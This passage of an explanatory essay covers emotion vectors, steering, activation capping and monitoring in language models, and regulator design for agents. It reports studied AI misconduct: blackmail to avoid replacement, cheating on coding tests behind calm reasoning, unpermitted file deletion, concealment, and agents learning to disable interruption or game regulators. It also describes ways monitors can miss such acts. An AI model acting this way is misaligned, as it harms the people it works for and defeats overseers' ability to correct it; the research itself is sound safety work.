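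Prompts that differ in only one number are a better test of whether the vectors reflect meaning. In one such test, a user says they have taken some Tylenol and asks for advice. As the dose rose from safe to life-threatening, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector became less active.

### Steering towards desperation

To find out whether a vector affects behaviour, researchers add it to the activations while the model runs:

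h ← h + s × N × v

Here h is the list of activations, v is the emotion vector scaled to length 1, N is the typical length of h at that layer, and s is the strength. A negative s pushes the activations away from the emotion. The weights and the prompt stay the same.

Sofroniew and colleagues first tested the model's stated preferences. They offered it pairs of activities from a list of 64 and converted its choices into Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector at a strength of 0.5 while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that the model had chosen half the time would then be chosen about 77% of the time with "blissful" and about 15% of the time with "hostile".

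Anthropic's summary of the study, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), reports that the vectors also affected more serious behaviour. In one test, the model acts as an email assistant at a fictional company and learns that another AI system is about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the change is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of such scenarios. Steering towards "desperate" raised the rate and steering towards "calm" lowered it. Goldenberg and Gross's *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) gives the rate as 72% when the researchers steered towards "desperate" and away from "calm", and 0% when they did the opposite. Anthropic notes that the released model rarely uses blackmail.

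Stronger steering towards an emotion did not always produce more of the same behaviour. Moderate steering towards "anger" increased blackmail, but at high strength the model revealed the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Steering away from "nervous" also increased blackmail.

Cheating on programming tasks followed the same pattern. The researchers gave the model tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass, such as summing a list of numbers in an impossibly short time. The "desperate" vector became more active after each failure, peaked when the model considered a trick that would satisfy the tests, and fell once the trick worked. Steering towards "desperate" increased cheating, and steering towards "calm" reduced it.

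Steering away from "calm" produced cheating with outbursts in capital letters. Steering towards "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but the written reasoning sometimes stayed composed and methodical, so someone who read only the text could have missed the change.

### How close is the resemblance?

| | Neuromodulators | Emotion vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Range of effects | one chemical can affect learning, movement and choice | one vector can affect preferences, blackmail and cheating |
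| Local response | depends on each cell's receptors | depends on each unit's trained weights |
| Content | changes how cells respond to other signals | also makes particular words more likely |
| Duration | up to hours, beyond the event that caused the release | follows the current text |
| Learning | can change how connections strengthen | no effect on fixed weights |

The vectors resemble neuromodulators mainly in that one signal changes many behaviours. But the vectors also carry content of their own. The "desperate" vector directly raises the probability of words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt", whereas norepinephrine does not favour any particular word.

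Adding a vector can still change how a unit responds to its other inputs. Suppose a unit with input x has an activity of 1/(1 + exp(−x)). If x rises from −3 to −2, the activity rises by 0.07. If steering has already added 3 to the input, the same increase takes x from 0 to 1 and raises the activity by 0.23. The unit now responds about three times as strongly to the same signal, much as a neuron would if norepinephrine had raised its gain.

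Emotion vectors differ from neuromodulators most clearly in duration, since they mostly represent whatever emotion matters for the current or next few words. If Claude writes a story, they follow the character's emotions and may return to the assistant's at the end. They also represent the user's emotions. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out that the model has separate representations for the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's. An animal's cortisol level, by contrast, reflects only its own condition.

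Attention, the mechanism that lets each token draw on earlier ones, can partly make up for the model's lack of a lasting state by giving it access to emotional content from many sentences before. In one experiment, a user said that married life had been "really hard" or "really good" lately, then described an anniversary party in the same words either way. In later layers, the "happy" vector differed between the two versions during the shared description and just before the reply.

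This kind of memory depends on the text. If the software running an agent shortens a long conversation and drops the sentence about the marriage, the difference may disappear too, whereas a hormone level would remain.

### Do the vectors change how the model works?

Goldenberg and Gross argue that Claude's vectors lack an essential function of emotion. Fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares a person to act, and these changes last for a while. In their view, the vectors influence what Claude writes in the same way as any other feature of the context, without reorganising attention, speed or motivation. They add that human emotions have no consistent pattern of brain activity, so a consistent "fear" vector looks more like a concept than an emotion.

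The point about consistency matters little to a designer, since a consistent signal is easier to use. Reorganisation is more important because a regulator needs settings that change how an agent works. The evidence on this differs across the three functions.

**Speed.** Steering can change how long a model deliberates. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, describes tests on coding sessions in which an earlier version of that model had taken a destructive action, such as deleting files without permission. The researchers cut off each session just before the destructive step and let the model continue from there. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made it less likely to stop and reason, and more likely to do damage. Steering towards "frustration" or "paranoia" had the opposite effects.

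This resembles a change in the decision threshold. A language model does much of its reasoning in text, so writing less of it before acting changes the model's processing too, even if Goldenberg and Gross could argue that deliberation is just more output.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, found similar effects in a small agent built on Qwen3-8B. They steered it along valence, arousal and dominance (the sense of being in control). At moderately high arousal, the agent revised its plans 46% less often than in the neutral state. Its overall success peaked at moderate levels, with a relative gain of 17% for arousal and 28% for dominance. These figures come from the best of several levels, so chance may have inflated them. In a separate logic test, steering random features changed performance much less, which suggests that the choice of features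 mattered.

**Motivation.** The changes in preferences, blackmail and cheating look like changes in motivation, but they may have a simpler explanation. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, found that steering Llama 3.1 8B towards higher arousal cut its refusals of harmful requests from 87% to 60% and made it agree with users' political opinions more often. They attribute this largely to steering directly changing the probabilities of a few words. Refusals tend to start with "I can't" and helpful replies with words like "Here". When they froze the scores of 21 such words after the first step, refusals fell from 87% to 26% even without steering, whereas freezing random words had no effect.

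This partly supports Goldenberg and Gross, because a small push towards certain words could look like a change in motivation. Such a push is a less obvious explanation for the composed cheating, which involved planning a trick over many steps. Sun, Yan and colleagues do not claim that word probabilities are the only mechanism.

**Attention.** There is little evidence that emotion vectors direct a model's attention. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) reports that, while a model wrote its replies, emotional words in the user's message received 1.89 times as much attention per token as the other words. This does not show that emotion vectors directed the attention, since emotional words may simply be more informative than words like "the". Steering with an emotion vector could in principle redirect attention, because a model computes its attention from its activations. One test would be to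 steer a model towards "afraid" and measure whether its attention narrows to the threatening parts of the text.

The objection is strongest on duration. A language model can keep a reply consistent with earlier events by attending to the context, but Sofroniew and colleagues found no emotional state that persists in the activity of the model they studied.

### Emotions or situations?

The two Claude studies seem to conflict. The "calm" vector reduced blackmail and cheating, while the "peaceful" and "relaxed" vectors increased destructive actions. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, suggests that the vectors partly track situations. People use the language of desperation to describe having no options left, so a vector extracted from desperate stories would also pick up that situation. Once the model finds a trick that passes the tests, it has an option again and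 the "desperate" vector's activation subsides.

On this reading, "paranoia" and the personality trait "perfectionist" both reduce destructive actions because both suggest a situation that calls for care. Steering with an emotion would work only when the emotion and the relevant situation occur together. Peiris proposes checking the emotion vectors in episodes where Claude Mythos Preview concealed what it had done. Anthropic analysed those episodes with other tools and did not report the emotion vectors. If the emotion vectors did not change while signals of concealment were active, an emotion monitor would have missed the concealment.

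For now, a designer cannot assume that a vector will have the effect its name suggests, even within one family of models.

### Steering as a runtime setting

A regulator could adjust the direction and strength of steering while an agent works. This requires access to the model's activations, which an ordinary API does not provide.

Mayoral-Vilches, Osuna and Cornago (2026), in *The Psychology of an AI Hacker*, tried this on a small cybersecurity model made by their company, Alias Robotics. Before each request, a classifier built into the model used the context to select the "calm", "serene" or "desperate" vector. The selection took about 80 milliseconds, or 2% of the time needed to generate a reply.

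| Steering | Gain over no steering (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Best single vector throughout | 2.1 |
| Vector chosen once per task | 1.6 |
| Vector chosen at every request | 4.2 |

Only the gain from choosing at every request was clearly distinguishable from zero. This suggests that changing the setting during the work can be better than fixing it in advance, although the test measured success at security tasks, not safety. "Desperate" raised the score about as much as "calm" did, whereas the two had opposite effects on cheating in Claude. Steering away from "calm" at one layer cut the model's original score by 71%.

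### Activation capping

Constant steering changes every reply, including those that were already fine, whereas activation capping intervenes only when a signal leaves its normal range. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) developed capping in *The Assistant Axis* to stop models from drifting out of their usual role as helpful assistants.

Researchers recorded the activations of three open models as they answered questions normally and while playing up to 275 characters, such as a consultant, a ghost or a jester. They subtracted the average activation across the characters from the average in the normal role, and called the resulting direction the assistant axis. Models stayed near the assistant end when helping with code or editing. They moved away from it when users disclosed emotional distress or pressed the models to reflect on their own nature.

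Let p be the model's position along this axis, v the axis scaled to a length of 1, and τ the lowest position allowed. The rule is

h ← h + max(0, τ − p) × v

If τ is 5 and the model is at 7, the rule changes nothing. If the model is at 3, the rule adds 2 to bring it back to 5. The rule fits the definition of a regulator because it measures the model's position and uses that to set the size of the push.

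Lu and colleagues tested capping on 1,100 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers by assigning the model a character. The best versions applied the cap at 8 of Qwen 3 32B's 64 layers and 16 of Llama 3.3 70B's 80. They set τ at the 25th percentile of the positions recorded earlier, which is close to the assistant's average. Harmful replies fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic's summary reports a reduction of roughly 50%.

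This is the best evidence that a regulator acting on a language model's internal activity can reduce harm with little loss of capability, but the protection is far from complete. An attack that worked 80% of the time would still work 32% of the time after a 60% reduction. Lu and colleagues also chose the layers and the threshold based on results from these same tests, so the benefit may be smaller against new attacks.

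The position on the axis, like the emotion vectors, mostly follows recent text. The user's latest message predicted where the model's next reply would land much better than it predicted how far the model would move from its previous position. The cap has no memory either, so it stops acting as soon as the position returns to normal. To get a slow response like cortisol's, a designer would have to average the position over many turns outside the model.

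The right threshold also depends on the language. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, found that Qwen 3 32B's ordinary state lay above the English threshold in English but below it in all 30 other languages they tested. A cap set in English would therefore change the model's activations during ordinary replies in those languages, and generally most in languages with little text online. The direction of the axis also varied, with similarity to the English axis ranging from 0.91 for Spanish to 0.38 for Swahili (1 means the same direction). They did not measure how capping affects replies in other languages, but their results suggest that each language needs its own calibration.

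### What a regulator could monitor

A regulator can monitor these signals without steering the model. Anthropic suggests that a spike in "desperate" or panic-related activity could serve as an early warning and trigger closer checks of the model's output. This would be most useful when the text looks calm, as it did in some of the cheating cases.

It matters where the vectors are measured because their activity changes with the text. Their activity just before Claude's reply had a correlation of 0.87 with their activity during the reply, compared with 0.59 for activity at the end of the user's message. A monitor that averaged activity over the whole conversation would confuse a desperate user with a model about to cheat.

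Anthropic already monitors internal signals on a large scale during training, using a wider set than the emotion vectors. For Claude Mythos Preview, an automated system flagged transcripts in which a signal for a concept such as deception or unsafe behaviour exceeded the 99th percentile of a reference set. The system then grouped the transcripts and removed harmless cases, such as the model reading about deception. People reviewed the most worrying groups. In one flagged episode, a signal for "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched for files that described how its task would be graded.

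The filtering is essential because a 99th-percentile threshold flags about 1% of ordinary transcripts for each signal. With 20 unrelated signals, about 18% of ordinary transcripts would trigger at least one alarm. The choice of signals matters just as much. In the tests on destructive actions, positive emotion vectors were more active than usual just before the damage, so an alarm for desperation alone would probably not have gone off.

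A regulator that both monitors and steers a model should take its readings before it steers, because adding the "calm" vector raises the "calm" reading whether or not the model behaves any better. Anthropic warns of a similar problem in training, where a model taught to suppress emotional expression might learn to hide the underlying signals. The company says it never used the monitored signals directly as a training target for Claude Mythos Preview.

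The safest response to an alarm may be to change something outside the model. If activation of the "desperate" vector keeps rising as a coding agent fails test after test, the regulator could end the attempt and ask a person for help. That would be sensible whether the vector tracks an emotion concept or just a lack of honest ways to pass the tests.

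## What goes wrong when a few global signals regulate everything?

A regulator can do harm even when it reads its signal correctly. In animals, the same chemical can steady one circuit and disrupt another, a larger dose can be worse than a smaller one, and a response that helps for minutes can cause disease over months. Artificial regulators have most of the same problems. They can also become unstable if their readings are slow, and agents may learn to influence them.

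### One chemical, different circuits

Some of the clearest evidence comes from the pyloric circuit, a small group of neurons that drives part of the crab's stomach with a regular three-part rhythm. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* analyses experiments in which researchers cut off the circuit's natural supply of neuromodulators and then added one substance at a time. Without neuromodulators, the rhythm was regular 39% of the time. Three of the substances raised this to between 69% and 78%, but serotonin lowered it to 27%.

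Serotonin also speeds up the rhythm in some animals and slows it in others. In spiny lobsters it sometimes has no effect on the speed, according to *Three members of a peptide family are differentially distributed*. In crayfish, serotonin strengthens or weakens one neuron's response to touch and other stimuli, depending on the animal's social status.

One reason is that circuits that behave alike can work differently. When a toxin blocks the neurons' sodium channels, the oscillations produced by two of the substances that steadied the crab's rhythm continue, while those produced by the third stop. Nobody could have predicted this from the normal rhythm. The neuroscientist Eve Marder reports something similar in *Beyond Optimality to Understanding Neuronal Circuits*. When her group varied the properties of small circuits and then added serotonin, the serotonin had a robust effect on the population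 as a whole, but some circuits responded differently from the majority.

In the mammalian brain, the same signal can also act differently in different regions. Avery and Krichmar note that background dopamine seems to act mainly on D2 receptors in the striatum but on D1 receptors in the prefrontal cortex, and that bursts do the reverse. In the rat cortex model by Colangelo and colleagues, dopamine, serotonin and acetylcholine each reach a different mix of layers and cell types. The model leaves out the chemical reactions that each receptor subtype starts inside a cell, so the real differences are probably larger.

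EBRAINS's *A new modelling framework reveals how neuromodulators reshape brain activity* describes models of seven types of neuron under five neuromodulators. Each neuromodulator either scaled a neuron's existing activity or switched it to a different kind. With a few tests, an engineer can detect a scaling effect but easily miss a switch. For example, in the earlier choice between a route with a reward of 10 and a cost of 4 and one with a reward of 7 and a cost of 0.5, an agent that multiplies costs by 0.8 or less takes the first route, but at 0.9 it takes the second.

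An artificial regulator has this problem too when its signal reaches many trained units, because training determines how each unit responds. For example, a few of Fumarola and Ruan's training runs produced policies that barely responded to their settings. A temperature applied only at the final choice has a more predictable effect because it acts in one place.

Using several signals together may make the response more uniform across individuals. *Convergent Comodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Circuit Output* (Schneider, Cronin and colleagues, 2024) proposes this for crabs, in which several neuromodulators activate the same electrical current through different receptors. Suppose a neuron has 8 receptors for one chemical and 4 for another, while the same neuron in a second crab has 4 and 8. Either chemical alone affects one crab twice as much as the other, but equal amounts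 of both together affect the two crabs equally.

### Too little and too much

Working memory keeps information available for seconds or minutes. *Inverted-U shaped dopamine actions on human working memory and cognitive control* (Cools and D'Esposito, 2011) describes a 1979 experiment in which monkeys that lost the dopamine in their prefrontal cortex did as badly on a memory test as monkeys that had lost the prefrontal cortex. Too much dopamine also impairs working memory, so a graph of performance against dopamine looks like an upside-down U. Animals respond at random when their D1 receptors are stimulated too little and keep repeating the same response when the receptors are stimulated too much.

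Dopamine may quiet all but the most active groups of cells. A moderate amount would then protect a memory from interference, but a large amount would also keep out new information.

The simplest formula for such a curve is

loss of performance = (D − D*)²

where D is the dopamine level and D* is the best level. Suppose D* is 5 and a drug adds 2. For someone who starts at 3, the loss falls from 4 to 0. For someone who starts at 5, it rises from 0 to 4, and for someone who starts at 4, it stays at 1. A trial with equal numbers of all three would find no average effect.

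Cools and D'Esposito report a similar pattern with bromocriptine, a drug that stimulates dopamine receptors. It helped people with low working-memory capacity and impaired people with high capacity. The same individual can also respond either way, depending on conditions. Floresco (2013), in *Prefrontal dopamine and behavioral flexibility*, describes rats that had to remember which arms of a maze still held food. A drug that stimulates D1 receptors worsened their recall after a 30-minute delay, when they normally remembered well. After 12 hours, when untreated rats had forgotten much more, the same doses improved recall in other rats.

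The curve is real but explains only a small part of the results. Weber, Conlon and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the inverted U*, combined 75 studies and found that it accounted for 10% of the variation in working memory, or 26% when they considered only D1 receptors. It is also unclear how to tell where a person sits on the curve. An early brain-imaging study suggested that people with low working-memory capacity make less dopamine in the striatum, but van den Bosch, Hezemans and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence for absence of links*, found no such relationship. The newer study included 100 people, according to *Neuropharmacology of language*.

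Other abilities follow different curves. When rats had to abandon one rule and learn another, stimulating D1 or D2 receptors did not affect their performance, and stimulating D4 receptors made it worse. Floresco therefore describes a "family of functions" instead of a single curve.

Many settings of artificial agents, such as temperature, also work best at an intermediate value. A regulator that always responds to poor performance by raising the setting can therefore keep making performance worse. In the formula above, if the setting is at 6, raising it to 7 increases the loss from 1 to 4, so the regulator raises it again. Trying small changes in both directions avoids this problem.

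A single global setting is also a compromise between tasks that need different values. If one task works best at 3 and another at 7, a global setting of 5 is off by 2 for both, whereas local settings would let each task use its own best value.

### Impulse-control disorders

Dopamine agonists are drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors directly. They relieve the movement problems of Parkinson's disease, but some patients who take them start to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively. In 2010, Daniel Weintraub and colleagues published a study of more than 3,000 patients. Penn Medicine reports that 17.1% of those taking an agonist had one of these compulsive disorders, compared with 6.9% of those not taking one.

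Those figures describe patients at one point in time. *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* (Corvol and colleagues, 2018) followed patients for up to five years. Among 306 patients who had no impulse control disorder at the start, an estimated 51.5% of those who had ever taken an agonist developed one within five years, compared with 12.4% of those who had not. The 12.4% estimate is uncertain (95% interval 4.8% to 30%) because few patients had never taken the drugs. *Clinical aspects of impulsive-compulsive behaviors under dopaminergic treatment* (Wolfschlag, Ståhl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 349 studies, mostly of Parkinson's disease, and found that most estimates of the share of patients affected lie between 15% and 35%.

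Doctors did not assign the drugs at random in these comparisons, so other differences between patients may explain part of the gap. But Corvol and colleagues found that the risk rose with both dose and duration, and that the disorders gradually disappeared after patients stopped the drug. Parkinson's disease itself cannot be the whole explanation, because people who take agonists for pituitary tumours have a higher risk too. *A systematic review and meta-analysis on impulse-control disorders* (2026) found that their odds of having these disorders were 2.39 times those of people who did not take the drugs.

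The evidence is mixed on whether these patients know as much as before and only value things differently. Wolfschlag and colleagues cite one study that found problems with planning and self-control in patients with every kind of impulse-control disorder, and several that found no cognitive differences.

In an artificial agent, the separation can be exact. Suppose a ticket costs 0.4 and has a 30% chance of paying 1. The agent gains 0.6 if it wins and loses 0.4 if it does not, so the ticket is worth

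0.3 × 0.6 − 0.7 × 0.4 = −0.10

and the agent declines it. If a regulator halves the weight of losses, the value becomes 0.18 − 0.14 = 0.04 and the agent buys. Its estimate of the odds is still correct, so a test of what the agent knows would find nothing wrong. Steering Claude towards "desperate" was similarly hard to detect from text, since it increased cheating while the written reasoning sometimes stayed calm. A designer therefore has to test what the agent chooses at each setting, including choices unrelated to the task that the setting is supposed to improve.

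### Allostatic load

Peter Sterling and Joseph Eyer introduced the term allostasis in the late 1980s for how the body stays stable by changing, for instance by raising cortisol to meet a threat. *Allostatic Load and Preterm Birth* explains that Bruce McEwen later called the accumulated wear and tear from this process allostatic load. In the short term, stress hormones release energy and help an animal survive, but *Mitochondrial Dysfunction* links prolonged or repeated rises in these hormones to high blood pressure, inflammation and a flattened daily cortisol rhythm.

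Load can build up when stress keeps recurring, a person cannot adapt to it, or the response fails to switch off after the stress ends (*The pivotal role of sleep in mediating the effects of life stressors*). Regulatory systems may also keep working but hold the body at the wrong levels, the ones it reached during chronic stress (*Integrating reflex, feedback, and prediction*).

Software has no arteries to damage, but a regulator can drift to a bad target in the same way. Suppose an agent's error rate is normally 10%, and an alarm sounds whenever the rate is at least 10 percentage points above a running average. The average moves 1% of the way towards the current rate at each step. If the error rate jumps to 30% and stays there, the gap starts at 20 points and shrinks to

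20 × 0.99ⁿ

after n steps. It falls below 10 points after 69 steps, and the alarm stops although the agent is still making three times as many errors as before. Comparing the rate with a fixed reference as well as the running average would keep the alarm on.

An agent that is still learning can also suffer lasting damage. After ten updates, an estimate retains 35% of its old value at a learning rate of 0.1, but only 0.1% at a rate of 0.5. A high rate that helps the agent adapt to a sudden change can erase useful knowledge if it stays high. A frozen policy keeps its weights, but months of excessive caution could still leave important work undone. The eight-day cortisol experiment suggested that duration may matter for risk-taking in people too.

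### Old readings and growing swings

Even a well-chosen signal can cause trouble if it arrives late. Suppose a regulator tries to keep a measure of caution at a target. The deviation, e, is the difference between the current level and the target, and at each step the regulator removes a fraction k of it:

e(next) = e(now) − k × e(now) = (1 − k) × e(now)

The deviation shrinks when 1 − k is between −1 and 1, that is, when k is between 0 and 2. At k = 1.2, the regulator overshoots slightly, but each deviation is a fifth as large as the last.

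If the reading is one step old, the rule becomes

e(next) = e(now) − k × e(previous)

The table starts with a sudden deviation of 10, before which the deviation was zero.

| Step | Current reading, k = 1.2 | Old reading, k = 1.2 | Old reading, k = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | −2 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −2 | 7.5 |
| 3 | −0.1 | −14 | 5 |
| 4 | 0 | −11.6 | 3.1 |
| 6 | 0 | 19.1 | 1.1 |
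| 9 | 0 | −25.5 | 0.2 |

With the old reading and k = 1.2, the regulator keeps correcting the first deviation after it has gone. If the deviation is multiplied by x at each step, then x² = x − k. When k is above 0.25, the two solutions are complex numbers of size √k, so the deviation swings back and forth, and the size of the swings is multiplied by √k at each step. The swings die out if k is below 1. At k = 1.2 they grow by about 10% per step.

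Older readings require gentler corrections. For a reading d steps old, the limit on k is 2 sin(π / (4d + 2)), which is 0.62 for two steps, 0.28 for five and 0.15 for ten.

A language model takes time to assess an agent's state. If the agent acts every two seconds and the assessment takes ten, the regulator uses a reading that is five steps old. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) analyses systems in which a language model supervises a faster controller. It treats the model's response time as such a delay, and a failed call as a lost message that leaves the previous setting in force.

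Infrequent readings cause a similar problem, even if each one is current and accurate. Suppose the regulator takes a reading every five steps and applies the same correction at each step in between. With k at 0.5, a deviation of 10 leads to five corrections of 5 each, so the next reading is −15 and the one after that is 22.5. The deviations shrink only if k is below 0.4.

The safe value also depends on how strongly the agent responds. If the regulator is set to remove 60% of the deviation but the agent responds twice as strongly as expected, k is actually 1.2. A regulator that is stable with one agent can therefore be unstable with another that responds more strongly to the same signal. Crab circuits also differ in this way, with some responding more strongly than others to the same signal.

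### Agents that influence their own regulator

Wolfschlag and colleagues describe a disorder in which patients compulsively take more of their dopamine medication despite its harmful effects. The drug changes what they want, which then determines how much of it they take. A learning agent can get into a similar loop if its actions affect its own settings.

In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike et al., 2017), an agent can walk to some gold, worth 50 points, or first drink whisky, worth 5, which makes most of its later moves random. Whether it learns to drink depends on how it estimates what will happen afterwards. An off-policy learner such as Q-learning assumes that it will choose the best action from then on. An on-policy learner such as Sarsa learns from its actual behaviour, including its random moves. If the agent collects only 20 points on average after drinking, and we ignore the penalty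 for each step, the on-policy learner values drinking at 25 and goes straight for the gold. The off-policy learner values it at 55 and drinks. In the experiments, the off-policy agent learned to drink and the on-policy agent learned to avoid the whisky.

The advantage reverses when the agent can disable its regulator. In another of these worlds, a supervisor sometimes stops the agent on its way to the goal, but the agent can prevent this by making a detour to press a button. If the goal is worth 10 and the supervisor stops the agent half the time, the trip is worth 5 on average. If pressing the button takes 1 off the reward, the trip is worth 9. A2C, an on-policy agent, learned to press it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) had shown that Q-learning does not learn to avoid interruptions in this way, because it does not count them as a consequence of its own choices.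 The same property makes it drink the whisky.

The choice of learning algorithm therefore doesn't solve both problems. These worlds are very small, but a regulator that makes an agent slower or more cautious creates the same incentive whenever caution reduces reward. If failed tests trigger the cautious mode, a coding agent that is still learning may find that it gets more reward by running fewer tests.

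A frozen policy cannot learn this trick at runtime, though it may have learned it in training if the regulator was already active then. A language-model agent could work it out from its instructions or from earlier events in a task, and then change its wording to suit the regulator. Wording can easily mislead a regulator. For example, Gubernaut's first version counted emotional apologies as further pressure.

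### Safeguards

A cap on each setting limits how far the regulator can push the agent. Du and Chan give a formula for this effect. If the controller's output changes by at most L per unit change in a setting, an error of δ in the setting changes the output by at most Lδ. With L at 2, an error of 0.1 changes the output by at most 0.2. But limits do not remove the instability. If the regulator in the table can correct at most 3 points per step, the old reading with k = 1.2 no longer produces growing swings, but the deviation ends up cycling between 3 and −3 indefinitely. Altered settings also need a time limit so that a failed call or a stuck alarm does not leave them in place for days.

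**Separating time scales.** Du and Chan recommend that the language model adjust only goals and limits, over seconds or minutes, while a fast controller with proven safety properties handles each action. They offer a template for a stability proof, not a finished one, and call the lack of such proofs the field's main open problem. By the delay formula, slower regulators can tolerate older readings, so one that removes 0.1% of the deviation each minute stays stable even if its readings are a day old. But, like the slow cortisol-like signal, it responds slowly, taking more than 11 hours to halve a deviation. Two regulators that affect the same behaviour should also work at different speeds, or each may keep reacting to the other's corrections.

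A useful log records the reading, when the regulator took it, the setting it requested and the setting the agent actually used. The last two would have exposed ZenBrain's disconnected channels. The log should also include observations of the agent's behaviour by others, because self-reports can miss a lot. In a Swiss study cited by Wolfschlag and colleagues, 17% of patients reported compulsive sexual behaviour, while relatives reported it in 55%. *Evaluating impulse control disorders in people with Parkinson's disease* notes that the link between these disorders and dopamine agonists was first published in 2006, several years after the newer drugs came into use. If an agent might influence its regulator, the readings should come from records that the agent cannot edit, and a sudden fall in alarms deserves as much attention as a rise.

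A global signal is easier to test across its whole range than several independent settings. If one signal controls five settings, ten levels of the signal produce ten combinations to test, while five independent settings with ten levels each produce 100,000. Even so, to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs 1% of the time, a tester needs about 300 runs at each level, or 3,000 for all ten. The tests should also begin from different states, since the same dose helped rats after a long delay and harmed them after a short one. They should include delayed and missing readings, because a regulator with k = 1.2 passes every test in which its readings are current.
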